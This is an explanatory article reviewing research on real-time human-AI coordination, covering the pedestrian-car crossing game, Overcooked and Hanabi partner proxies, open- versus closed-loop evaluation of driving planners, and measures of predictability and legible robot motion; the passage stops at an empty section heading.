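# Human-AI coordination in shared real-time tasks: measuring whether agents are considerate, predictable and natural partners

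## Shared real-time tasks and what a good partner is

In real-time human-AI coordination, a person and an AI system adjust to each other while both are acting. This matters in traffic, warehouses, kitchens and video games. Researchers study it by giving people and AI agents (the AI systems that act as partners) small shared tasks and recording what happens. In a typical case, a pedestrian and a self-driving car are heading at right angles toward a crossing without traffic lights, and they will reach it at the same time unless one changes speed.

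When a pedestrian and a self-driving car approach the same crossing, they pass safely if one speeds up and the other keeps its pace. If both speed up or both keep their pace, they reach the same spot at the same time. The pedestrian's best move therefore depends on what the car is going to do. The car's controller faces the same problem, and its forecast has to include how the pedestrian will interpret the car's own movements. People mostly settle this without speaking, through small changes of speed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the crossing into a laboratory game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. They describe a good encounter as one in which one party claims priority while the other yields.

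The crossing is a shared dynamic task, in which two or more parties act at the same time and each one's next move depends on what the others are doing. In chess, by contrast, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and the opponent's reply arrives complete. Yang and colleagues point out that most attempts to teach AI systems human social norms have used turn-based settings like this, where the system deliberates, acts and gets feedback after the round. At a crossing, the car keeps moving while the system deliberates, so even doing nothing affects what happens next.

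An AI that only gives advice leaves the decision to a person. When a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan, for example, the doctor can overrule it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) contrast such non-binding suggestions with work in which the person and the AI both take actions that directly change the outcome. In that kind of work, the person can't overrule an action the AI has already taken, such as driving into a gap in traffic.

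An agent that beats people at a game may not be good at playing alongside them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a small example in which the AI goes left or right, and then the human does. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the AI plans for the human's best reply and picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human blunders, and the AI gets 7. When both receive the same payoff, the AI goes left, counting on the human to complete the best joint result, worth 8. The human blunders again, and both get 1, the worst result available. The AI wrongly expects the human to play optimally in both games, but the mistake hurts it only in the cooperative one.

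### Predictable, considerate, natural

A score records how an encounter ended but may leave out much of what the partner experienced during it, so researchers also try to measure qualities of the agent's behaviour. Predictability is how well a partner can foresee what the agent will do or how the encounter will end. Considerateness is how far the agent takes account of the partner's intentions, effort and gains. Naturalness is how closely the agent's behaviour resembles a person's, judged either from its recorded movements or by the partner.

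A courteous human driver is usually considerate, predictable and natural, so it is easy to treat these qualities as one. A machine can have one without the others. For example, a delivery robot that always stops completely when a person comes within three metres is predictable after a couple of encounters. But it is inconsiderate in a narrow corridor, where the person has to squeeze past or back out every time, even though the robot could let both of them through by moving half a step to the side.

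The opposite case is a kitchen robot that keeps changing its job to suit the cook. It puts down an onion and goes for a plate as soon as the cook seems to need one. But the cook was about to fetch the plate because the robot had the onion, and now has to guess again. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argued in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that the more an automated system adapts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the system's changes are confusing.

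An agent can be natural without being considerate or predictable. A driving program that faithfully copied human drivers would also copy those who speed up to close a gap, so it would be natural but inconsiderate. Conversely, a car that showed a countdown on its bonnet before moving off would be unlike any human driver, but pedestrians might find it very easy to deal with.

### What partners need from each other

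Joint activity theory is one account of why these qualities matter. It grew out of Herbert Clark's 1996 analysis of how much coordination an ordinary conversation takes. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's ideas to relay races, football coaching and driving in traffic, and then to machines. It defines an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece independently in different rooms do not meet this definition.

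Partners in a joint activity need common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they can rely on. They bring some of it with them, build some from what has happened so far, and see some in the present scene. In a relay race, when the incoming runner calls "stick", the waiting runner knows to reach back for the baton. Common ground also decays, and Klein and colleagues treat it as something that partners keep testing and repairing, which takes effort.

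Common ground supports the second requirement, interpredictability, which means that each partner can predict the other's actions with reasonable accuracy. This requires each partner to act in ways the other can predict. The third requirement is directability, the capacity to redirect the other's actions as conditions change and to let the other do the same. Without it, partners could not correct a bad plan even if they predicted each other perfectly.

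All this rests on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep the coordination going. In their example of a convoy, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice now has to drive more slowly, without weaving through traffic or taking a shortcut that would lose him. If she decides to drop out, she has to tell him. Considerateness in a shared task often means giving up some speed or convenience so that the other party can keep up.

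Strangers who meet at a street crossing want different things, but Klein and colleagues still count traffic as a joint activity because people can cooperate simply so that each may reach their own goal safely. It is a hard case because strangers in traffic have little time for explicit agreement and no precedents from earlier dealings with each other. Of the coordination devices that Klein and colleagues list, that leaves convention and whatever the scene makes obvious, such as one party being much closer to the crossing. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and Nathanael (2020) found that research on road users lacks shared models and terms despite a long tradition of study.

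People often predict what a teammate will do by asking what they would do in the teammate's place, but *Ten Challenges* warns that this usually fails with an artificial agent. Naturalness therefore has a practical use, although the theory does not require it. If an agent moves as a person would, its partner can keep predicting it this way.

Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson later turned the theory into eight characteristics of a good agent, which *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) used as the basis for a questionnaire. A good agent makes its state and intentions visible, lets others follow its progress, communicates politely and to the point, and knows its own limits. It is also reliable, takes direction, attends to what is most important, and manages the dependencies between its own work and its partner's. Several of these are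 easiest to picture with speech or a screen, but at a crossing that takes six seconds, the agent has little besides its speed to show them with.

### The crossing game, the kitchen and the moving targets

In the crossing game of Yang and colleagues, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Each moves along a fixed straight path, and players can change only their speed, using the plus and minus keys. The pedestrian's path averages 17.5 metres and the car's 35. The car's speeds and accelerations are double the pedestrian's, so the same behaviour brings both to the crossing at about the same time. The simulation updates 20 times a second.

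Both players start each trial with 50 points. Every second that a player spends accelerating or braking costs 50/3 points, or about 16.7, until the 50 are gone. Holding a steady speed costs nothing, and the first player to pass gets 50 points more. With *t* for the seconds spent changing speed, a player's score without a collision is

score = 50 − min(50, (50/3) × *t*) + (50 if first across)

The trial ends when one player has fully crossed or the two collide. A collision replaces the car's score with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

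These rules reproduce the dilemma of the street. In an even start the pedestrian is 15 metres from the crossing at 1.5 metres per second, and the car is 30 metres away at 3 metres per second, so each would arrive in ten seconds. One second of acceleration takes either of them to top speed. Suppose that each player makes a single choice at the outset, to do that or to hold, and sticks to it. The points then work out as follows, with the pedestrian's first:

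| | Car holds its speed | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian holds speed** | −150 / −100 | 50 / 83 |
| **Pedestrian speeds up** | 83 / 50 | −150 / −100 |

Real players can change their minds halfway, and how they do it is much of what makes the game interesting. But the table shows why an agent needs a forecast, and why one number is not enough to judge the agent. The total score, both players' points added together, is 133 in either of the good cells, so we need the self-score, one player's points alone, to tell who gave way. Without a collision, the total can range from 50, when both players have used up their starting points on speed changes, to 150, when neither has changed speed.

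Two players who start even cannot reach a total of 150, because they collide if both hold their speed. They can reach it if one of them has a large enough head start. The experimenters varied the starting positions and speeds to favour the pedestrian, the car or neither, which gave nine starting conditions. Each session with people included three people and a simple rule-based program. The experimenters rotated the partners, and nobody knew whom they were facing in a given trial. This made it hard for two players to build the kind of precedent that Klein and colleagues describe.

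Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game, puts two cooks in a small shared kitchen. The cooks place three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks a reward of 20. The five kitchen layouts range from a cramped room where the cooks easily collide to a divided one where neither can serve a dish alone.

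Other researchers have used the same kitchen but changed details of the task. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the cooks make tomato soup. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a delivered dish is worth 1 point and a round lasts 1,000 steps. Raw scores from different Overcooked studies are therefore not comparable.

In the target-interception game of Mayer and colleagues, a person and an agent move around a circular field and catch drifting targets worth up to 15 points each. A player clicks on a target, the software steers the player's marker to the best interception point, and whoever gets there first earns the points for the team. The two easily end up chasing the same target when there are at most 5 in the field, while with 15 there are usually enough for both.

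This last game lets researchers program considerateness directly. Mayer and colleagues gave two of their agents the same planning method. One, named Ignorant, receives no information about which target the human has clicked, so it may well go after the same one. The other, Omit, receives that information and removes the human's target from its list, along with any others the human will catch on the way. Any difference in how well people do with the two agents, or how they feel about them, is therefore due to that one change.

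The games also differ in who gets the points. In Overcooked both cooks always receive the same reward, so an agent that leaves all the walking to its partner can score the same as one that shares it. An observer has to look at their movements to tell them apart. The interception game displays individual scores and a team score, but the team score is the stated goal. The crossing game is the only one in which each player has a private interest that can conflict with the other's.

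### Live partners, recordings and the human yardstick

Any of these games can serve for a closed-loop test, in which the partner, either a person at a keyboard or a program, can react to what the agent does. In an open-loop test, the agent acts against a recording of a partner, who cannot react. Suppose the agent, playing a pedestrian, steps out early in front of a recorded car. A live driver might have braked, but the recorded car drives on, and the test registers a danger that the agent might not have caused with a live driver. The error can also run the other way, when a recorded driver brakes for a person whom the agent has replaced, and the agent benefits from braking that its own behaviour would not have prompted.

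Researchers usually judge a result by comparing it with a human-human baseline, which is how well pairs of people do on the same task. Yang and colleagues report that one of their agents, when paired with people, beat this baseline. The baseline reflects how a particular group of people performed under particular conditions, including their collisions and hesitations. Two strangers with six seconds to coordinate may fall well short of the best result the rules allow.

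## Recorded, simulated and live partners

An agent's test partner can be a recording of a person, a program that stands in for one, or a person at a keyboard. A recording is easy to reuse and puts every agent in exactly the same situation, but it cannot respond to what the agent does. A program can respond, but how closely its responses resemble a person's depends on its data and training. Agents will eventually work with live partners, but researchers have to recruit and pay them and cannot rerun a game with them under identical conditions.

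Yang and colleagues used recorded, simulated and live partners in the crossing game, and the size of each test reflects the effort it took. They tested 20 combinations of language model and prompt on 6,924 recorded situations each. They ran 1,000 games for each pairing of programs, and four agents played 432 games each with people.

### Language models against a recording

The situations come from 3,456 crossing games that 96 people had played with each other. Yang and colleagues picked out moments that reflected a clear decision. The player began to accelerate in a third of them, began to brake in another third, and kept a steady speed in the rest. At each moment, a language model takes over from that player. Its prompt contains the rules, the scoring, and the positions and speeds of both players over the past second. The model gives a target speed every half second for two seconds, while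 the other player's recorded movements continue unchanged. Yang and colleagues stopped at two seconds because the longer the model is in control, the less the recording resembles what a live player would do.

A game lasts about six seconds, so two seconds often end before anyone has crossed. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the human games to forecast the ending. From the last second of movement, it estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian will pass first, that the car will, or that they will collide. The collision figure for one situation is the average of these estimates over the 40 simulation steps in the window:

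mean collision probability = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₄₀) / 40

The mean probability of passing first is calculated the same way, using the estimate for whichever side the model controls. A good agent keeps the collision figure low while still passing first its share of the time.

Before averaging the forecasts, Yang and colleagues divide the network's raw outputs by 4, which pulls the three probabilities closer together. A forecast of 90%, 8% and 2% would become roughly 52%, 28% and 20%. The averages can therefore be used to compare agents with people, but they aren't real collision rates.

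The five models were GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Yang and colleagues chose lightweight models to imitate the limits on time and thought that people face in such encounters. We can't tell from the results how the largest models of 2026 would play.

Each model played under four prompts. The plain prompt only describes the task and the situation. The predict-the-opponent prompt also tells the model to forecast the other player's movement over the next second before choosing a speed. The risk-averse prompt gives the model a personality that fears a collision more than it wants to get across. The social-norm prompt adds rules that Yang and colleagues drew from successful human games, such as braking if both sides are still pushing ahead late in the game. For the opening second, this prompt practically tells the model to accelerate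 if it has a head start and otherwise to hold speed.

Compared with the people they replaced, the models did as follows:

| Model | Plain prompt: collision | Plain prompt: passing first | Social-norm prompt: collision | Social-norm prompt: passing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | higher | no higher | lower | same |
| **Gemini** | higher | no higher | lower | same |
| **Llama** | higher | no higher | lower | same |
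| **Doubao** | higher | higher | no higher | higher |
| **GPT** | lower | lower | lower | lower, but by the least of the four prompts |

Asking the models to predict the opponent changed little. DeepSeek held its speed at 66.5% of the moments under the plain prompt and at 70.0% when it had to predict first, whereas people held theirs at a third. The risk-averse prompt reduced the collision figure, but the models then passed first less often than people. Under this prompt, Llama braked at 56.5% of the moments and GPT accelerated at only 11.1%. Under the social-norm prompt, DeepSeek held its speed at 43.6% of the moments, which was still more often than people did but much closer to their figure.

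The comparison with people warrants caution. As in any open-loop test, the recorded player was responding to someone else, which can help or hurt the model's score. The scoring network also learned only from human games. A model that holds its speed twice as often as people do will get into positions that people rarely reach, so the network has had few examples of them. The network's forecasts also reflect how games between two people usually continue, but here one of the players is a language model.

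The social-norm prompt also includes an estimate of how selfishly each side is playing and a running total of how uncertain the outcome has been, which the other prompts lack. Yang and colleagues compute that total with the same network that later scores the model, so this prompt gives the model part of the information used to score it. This probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because DeepSeek's collision figure also fell when the prompt included only the rules about which side has the advantage, which don't use the network's forecasts.

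### What driving research found about recordings

Developers of self-driving cars have for years tested planners, the programs that choose a car's path, against recordings. Their terms differ slightly from those used for the crossing game. In driving, an open-loop test often measures only how far a planned path lies from the one a human driver took. In an intermediate test, called non-reactive simulation, the car follows its own plan while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in a recording. This is the closest counterpart to the test of the language models.

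*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed that comparing a planner's path with a human's can be a misleading test of how well it drives. A small neural network scored 86 out of 100 for matching human paths, but 54 for driving among simulated cars that could react. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old, which follows its lane and keeps a safe distance, scored 38 for matching and 77 for driving. The network's small errors accumulated once it was steering, and in one example it left the road.

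Dauner and colleagues also replayed the human drivers' own recorded paths. The paths scored 94 when the surrounding traffic was also recorded and 80 when it could react. The driving was identical in both runs, but in the second the other cars no longer made the moves the driver had been responding to. Those cars followed the same older rule-based model, so a simulated partner can spoil a comparison, as a recorded one can.

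Newer scores based on recordings are much better at predicting closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a planned path against recorded traffic for collisions, progress and staying on the road. The other benchmark tests closed-loop driving in a simulator where traffic reacts. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The older measure, distance from the human path, had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving.

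But one of the eight planners, SafeDrive, had the best safety scores on NAVSIM and came third overall there, then dropped to fifth in the reactive simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. A car that keeps well away from others looks very safe in recorded traffic, but in reactive traffic it can fail to take gaps and is penalized for driving too slowly. Recordings can also make aggressive driving look safer than it is, since a recorded car that is cut off carries on, where a real one might brake hard or swerve. Eight planners are a small sample, and repeated closed-loop runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points.

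*iPad* (2025) introduced another driving planner and compared versions of it saved at different stages of training. The versions with better collision scores against replayed traffic tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. The suggested explanation is again that the replayed cars do not react.

Closed-loop tests can also reveal differences between agents with similar overall scores. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, two planners got nearly the same total score in closed-loop driving, but one completed more of its routes by driving aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. A replay cannot show this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. The crossing test avoids part of the problem by reporting the chance of passing first alongside the chance of a collision, which makes it clear when an agent avoids collisions by rarely going first.

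The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives to what the human did. It recommends supporting strong claims about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

### Building a stand-in for a person

Researchers who want a partner that reacts, but don't want to recruit people, can train a program called a human proxy on records of human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to make and check one for the card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. The best possible score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. Players take turns, so these proxies can't be used to study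 timing, but the method also works for real-time games.

Dizdarević and colleagues used records of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. They first trained a network to predict the human player's next move, a method called behavioural cloning. The resulting imitators played badly in situations the records didn't cover, and teams of three imitators scored 0 in 66% to 76% of games.

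Next, Dizdarević and colleagues let each imitator improve through self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself and learns from the score. Self-play alone tends to produce private conventions that no human would understand. To prevent this, they added a penalty for departing from the original imitator:

training loss = (1 − *λ*) × game loss + *λ* × distance from the imitator

The weight *λ* ranges from 0, where training rewards only the score, to 1, where it rewards only staying close to the imitator. The distance is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions over the next move. After this training, all the proxies scored 0 in fewer than 0.4% of their self-play games.

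Improving the two-player proxies made them slightly worse at imitating people. They predicted the exact human move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the imitators they started from. In other respects they stayed close to human play. When they could give a hint, they did so on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for the people in the records.

Developers could easily train an agent to suit one particular proxy, so Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server and give each registered entrant a single run of 1,000 games. An agent trained only through self-play averaged 10.16 points with the two-player proxies. The best agent, which also used no human data but was trained with a method designed for unfamiliar partners, averaged 21.04. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, and 9.91 when the prompt explained the conventions common on the site,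 though it played only 100 games.

These checks compare the proxies with records of people and with imitators trained on the same records. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

### When people replace the proxy

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the same agents with a proxy and with people in Overcooked. The agents came from four methods, HSP, MEP, COLE and FCP, which each generate a varied population of artificial partners and then train one agent to play with all of them. FCP is the method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. HSP allows for human biases by giving some training partners hidden preferences.

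In one kitchen, cooperation is optional. The cooks can each make soup alone, or one can pass onions over a long counter to save the other the walk. In the second kitchen neither cook can finish a soup without the other. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot. They also paired the agents with copies of themselves and, in the optional kitchen, with a scripted partner that keeps putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. The average rewards were:

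| Agent | Optional: scripted partner | Optional: copy of itself | Optional: proxy | Optional: people | Required: proxy | Required: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HSP** | 0 | 120 | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| **MEP** | 43 | 100 | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| **COLE** | 36 | 120 | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| **FCP** | 0 | 60 | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In the optional kitchen, HSP scored highest with the proxy, 60 points ahead of COLE. With people, HSP scored 35 points below COLE, and the order of the top three reversed. Every agent scored lower with people than with the proxy. COLE lost about a quarter of its reward, while HSP and FCP each lost about three quarters. A developer with only the proxy results would have picked HSP, and one with only the self-play results could not have chosen between HSP and COLE.

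With the scripted partner, HSP never used the onions on the counter, and the pair earned nothing. A rigid script doesn't behave much like a real person, but it can expose a specific weakness that a more flexible partner would hide by doing the work itself.

The human results are also uncertain. Of the 36 participants, 23 had never played Overcooked, so the agents may have struggled with beginners in particular. With so few people, chance could also explain some of the reordering, especially in the second kitchen, where HSP and COLE finished only 4 points apart. Chance alone is a less plausible explanation for the 95-point swing between them in the optional kitchen.

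Agents sometimes rank the same with simulated partners as with human ones. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, compared their new agent, IAD, with an older one called HiPT in five Overcooked kitchens. IAD was ahead in all five, both with an imitation-based proxy and with 24 people recruited online. But its reward was higher with people in one kitchen (198, against 124 with the proxy) and lower in another (60, against 97). So we can't estimate the result with people by subtracting a fixed amount from the proxy result. Ahmad and colleagues note that proxies of this kind sometimes stall, which would lower the reward of any agent paired with them.

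These studies don't suggest that a large lead with a proxy is more likely to hold up with people than a small one. In the same optional-cooperation kitchen, IAD led HiPT by 9 points with the proxy and stayed ahead with people, while HSP's 60-point lead over COLE disappeared with people. The proxies, agents and participants all differed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. For now, a proxy seems useful for finding agents that fail badly, but less useful for deciding which of several decent agents people would do best with.

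### Live play, with copies of a language model

The result of a live test can depend heavily on who takes part. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. The agents did better overall and tended to do well with non-experts, but the experts were clearly better partners for other experts. Each group played so few games that the margins of error were large.

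Yang and colleagues concluded that language models answer too slowly to play the crossing game directly with people. Instead, they used distillation, training four small, fast networks, one for each prompt, to reproduce the decisions of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Then 24 new participants played against these networks.

The live test therefore evaluates the copies. Yang and colleagues give no figure for how closely these match DeepSeek's decisions, and they could differ in several ways. Each copy receives the last second of movement, the time elapsed and which side it is playing, instead of a prompt. It then chooses whether to accelerate, brake or hold, along with a target speed. The copy of the social-norm model also lacks the estimates of selfishness and uncertainty that the original had in its prompt. All four copies learned from decisions that DeepSeek made in two-second stretches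 against recordings. In a full game with a person, a copy soon reaches situations created by its own earlier moves, as did the driving network that matched human paths well and then left the road.

A separate controller also runs between each copy and the screen. Every half second the copy proposes a target speed, but the controller accepts a new one only when the player has nearly reached the old one and has been moving steadily. This prevents abrupt changes in target speed, which a human partner would notice. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that this kind of layer can decide the outcome when driving planners are compared. Some planners that had improved after training on a driving score did worse than before the training when the simulator used a different method to turn their plans into motion.

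The copy of the social-norm model did best with people, which agrees with the open-loop test. The predict-the-opponent prompt, however, hardly changed how often DeepSeek accelerated, braked or held its speed against recordings, yet the copy trained on that prompt had roughly two and a half times the total score of the plain-prompt copy when playing with people. Small differences between single decisions may add up over a whole game, or the copying may have exaggerated them. We can't tell which without a measure of how faithful the copies are.

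The open-loop test also understated the value of the rules about which side has the advantage. Adding them to a prompt that already contained one of the other social norms sometimes did not change the collision figure. But when Yang and colleagues then had each copy play against itself, the copies without these rules consistently scored lower. Two identical players who start even tend to make the same move at the same moment, so they need a reason for one of them to go first.

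## Measuring predictability

Researchers use the word predictability for how well an observer can anticipate an agent's next action, the goal behind its movement, or the outcome of the interaction. For a pedestrian watching a car approach a crossing, these are whether the car will brake in the next half second, whether it is going to give way, and who will cross first. Researchers can measure the predictability of the next action by asking people to forecast it and counting the correct answers. They can measure the predictability of the goal by timing how long an observer takes to recognise it. To measure the predictability of the outcome, they can have a model forecast it at every moment of the interaction and record how early the model gives one outcome a high probability.

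An agent can be predictable in one sense but not in another. If a car slowed down and sped up again every two seconds, a pedestrian who had noticed the pattern could easily forecast its movement from moment to moment, but still wouldn't know who was going to cross first.

### Forecasting the next action

A count of correct forecasts means little unless we know how many someone would get right by always making the same guess. In the open-loop test of Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek with the plain prompt held its speed about twice as often as people did, so someone who always guessed "hold" would have been right about twice as often with DeepSeek as with the people it replaced. Yet DeepSeek had a higher collision figure than they did.

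People predict a system's behaviour well if they have the right idea of what it is doing. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) compared participants' accuracy with how closely their mental model of an algorithm matched its real objective. Participants with a complete match predicted 97.5% of its behaviour correctly, and those with a close match predicted 90%. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a close or complete match. The share was 61% among those whose algorithm met the three criteria in the title, and less than 1% among the rest.

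People can also forecast well without having found the rule. In the same study, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a mental model that had little or nothing in common with the algorithm's objective. They may predict wrongly when the situation changes. In a shared dynamic task, the partner also has to work out the rule while playing, and has only about six seconds to do so in a single crossing with a stranger.

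Human forecasters are slow and expensive, so researchers want a program that forecasts as well as they do. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built one called ROTE. A language model receives a record of a player's moves and writes many short programs that could have produced them, such as a routine for patrolling a border and chasing anyone who appears. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits the record. Each program assigns most of the probability to the action it predicts and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

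Suppose there are five possible actions, and each program assigns 90% probability to the action it predicts and 2.5% to each of the other four. If program A would have produced all three moves seen so far, its likelihood is 0.9³, or 0.729. Program B missed one of the three, so its likelihood is 0.9² × 0.025, or about 0.02. If the two seemed equally plausible beforehand, A now gets about 97% of the weight and almost entirely determines the forecast of the next move.

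ROTE predicted people's moves in a small grid world about as accurately as other people did, but each person played alone, so no move depended on a partner's. Researchers could use a program like this to screen agents for behaviour that is hard to predict, but they would first have to show that the agents it predicts poorly are the same ones people find hard to predict when playing alongside them.

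*Moving Out* (2025), a study of physical collaboration between people and AI, suggests how much prediction can help a team, although here the agent predicts its partner. The agent chose among four candidate actions by simulating the outcome of each, using a prediction of what its partner would do. The prediction came within 10% of the partner's real action 71% of the time. In one set of tasks, the agent picked the right candidate 62.5% of the time. When the experimenters replaced its predictions with random partner actions, that fell to 25.4%, about the same as choosing at random.

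### Steady timing in human pairs

People also make themselves easier to predict. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011) asked pairs of participants to coordinate key presses in a two-choice task without continuous or rhythmic information about each other's actions. Participants made their timing less variable, and lower variability was associated with better coordination. Someone who presses after 390, 400 and 410 milliseconds is easier to match than someone who presses after 300, 400 and 500, although the average is the same.

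In *Making oneself predictable*, low variability went with good coordination when pairs meant to coordinate, but not when they did independent tasks next to each other. This suggests that steady timing isn't simply a mark of people who are good at the task. *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* reports a later experiment by Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, in which people moved faster and less variably when they couldn't see their partner than when they could. They coordinated equally accurately in both conditions, so steadiness seems to have made up for the missing view. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* describes similar findings for joint grasping, where leaders tend to vary their movements less as a signal to followers.

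The spread of an agent's timing is easy to compute from a log, without asking anyone to predict the agent's behavior. It measures the agent's consistency, which helps only a partner who has had a chance to learn the pattern. If a car always began braking two seconds before the crossing, its timing would have no spread, but a pedestrian meeting it for the first time would not know when to expect the braking.

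Other measures of the agent alone may reflect something partners care about. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied Hanabi agents with 241 people and found that measures such as the diversity of an agent's actions predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did. However, this is evidence about which agents people like, and people may like a partner whose actions they can't predict.

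### Whether adaptation makes an agent harder to foresee

*Ten Challenges* warned that a system which keeps adapting to its operator can become confusing. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid similar confusion with the rule-based program that filled the fourth seat in their human experiment. The program continually adjusts its speed to the state of the game until both players are close to the crossing. It then decides once, either to rush through or to brake, and keeps to that decision until the end, because wavering could confuse the other player. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with a version that goes on adjusting, so we don't know how much this helped.

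People don't always dislike agents that adapt to them. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study in which 119 people played four-minute rounds with an adaptive agent and two others. Teams with the adaptive agent scored highest. People also trusted it more and found it more fluent to work with than an agent trained to give the best response to a population of partners. The questionnaires covered workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction, but not whether people could tell what the agent would do next.

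The partner can also predict an adaptive agent more easily than an onlooker can, because the partner knows their own plans. If a car brakes whenever the pedestrian speeds up, the pedestrian can forecast the braking, but an onlooker who can't tell what the pedestrian is about to do can't. Regular adaptation like this could make an agent easier to deal with, while an agent that changed how it responded halfway through would probably be harder. None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to have people forecast the same agent with its adaptation switched on and off.

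### Expected movements and revealing movements

When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, most people would expect its hand to move straight toward the cup. But at first, the hand could be heading for either one. If it swings out to the side first, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for, although few people would have expected that path.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

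Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they describe efficiency with a cost *C*, which could be as simple as the length of the path. The lower the cost of the whole path, the more predictable it is:

predictability = exp(−*C*)

For legibility, the model estimates how likely an observer would find each goal after seeing only part of the movement. It works out how much of a detour the hand has made if it is really heading there:

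detour = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

*P*(goal, given the path so far) ∝ *P*(goal) × exp(−detour)

The probabilities of all the goals must add up to 1. The legibility of a movement that lasts *T* seconds is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal at time *t*) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

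Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 to the right. Each is 50 centimetres away, and every 10 centimetres of path adds a penalty of 1. The hand is going for the right cup. If it moves its first 10 centimetres straight toward that cup, the detour is zero for the right cup and about 8 centimetres for the left, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 69%. If the hand moves its first 10 centimetres sideways to the right, the detours are about 5 and 17 centimetres, and the probability rises to 77%. But the 5-centimetre detour lowers the path's predictability score to 62% of the straight path's.

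A planner that optimized only for legibility would keep exaggerating the robot's motion. Dragan and Srinivasa show that in some scenes the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable, and people may then conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. To prevent this, they cap the cost of the path. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they found that exaggeration below such a cap made movements more legible to novices, while exaggeration beyond it made people less confident about the robot's goal.

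To test whether the two properties conflict for real observers, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Their videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching along both a straight and an exaggerated path. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated the match from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Averaged over the three characters, the straight path had a small advantage of 0.8 points in matching expectations. The exaggerated path had a small advantage on a score that combined speed and correctness in naming the goal, 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5.

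However, people did not expect HERB to take the straight path. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how the robot would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come from the side, one expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another imagined it grasping the bottle from above. Calculating predictability from a single cost function assumes that observers expect the same motion, but they may not when the robot is unfamiliar.

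### A live test, and a problem with ratings

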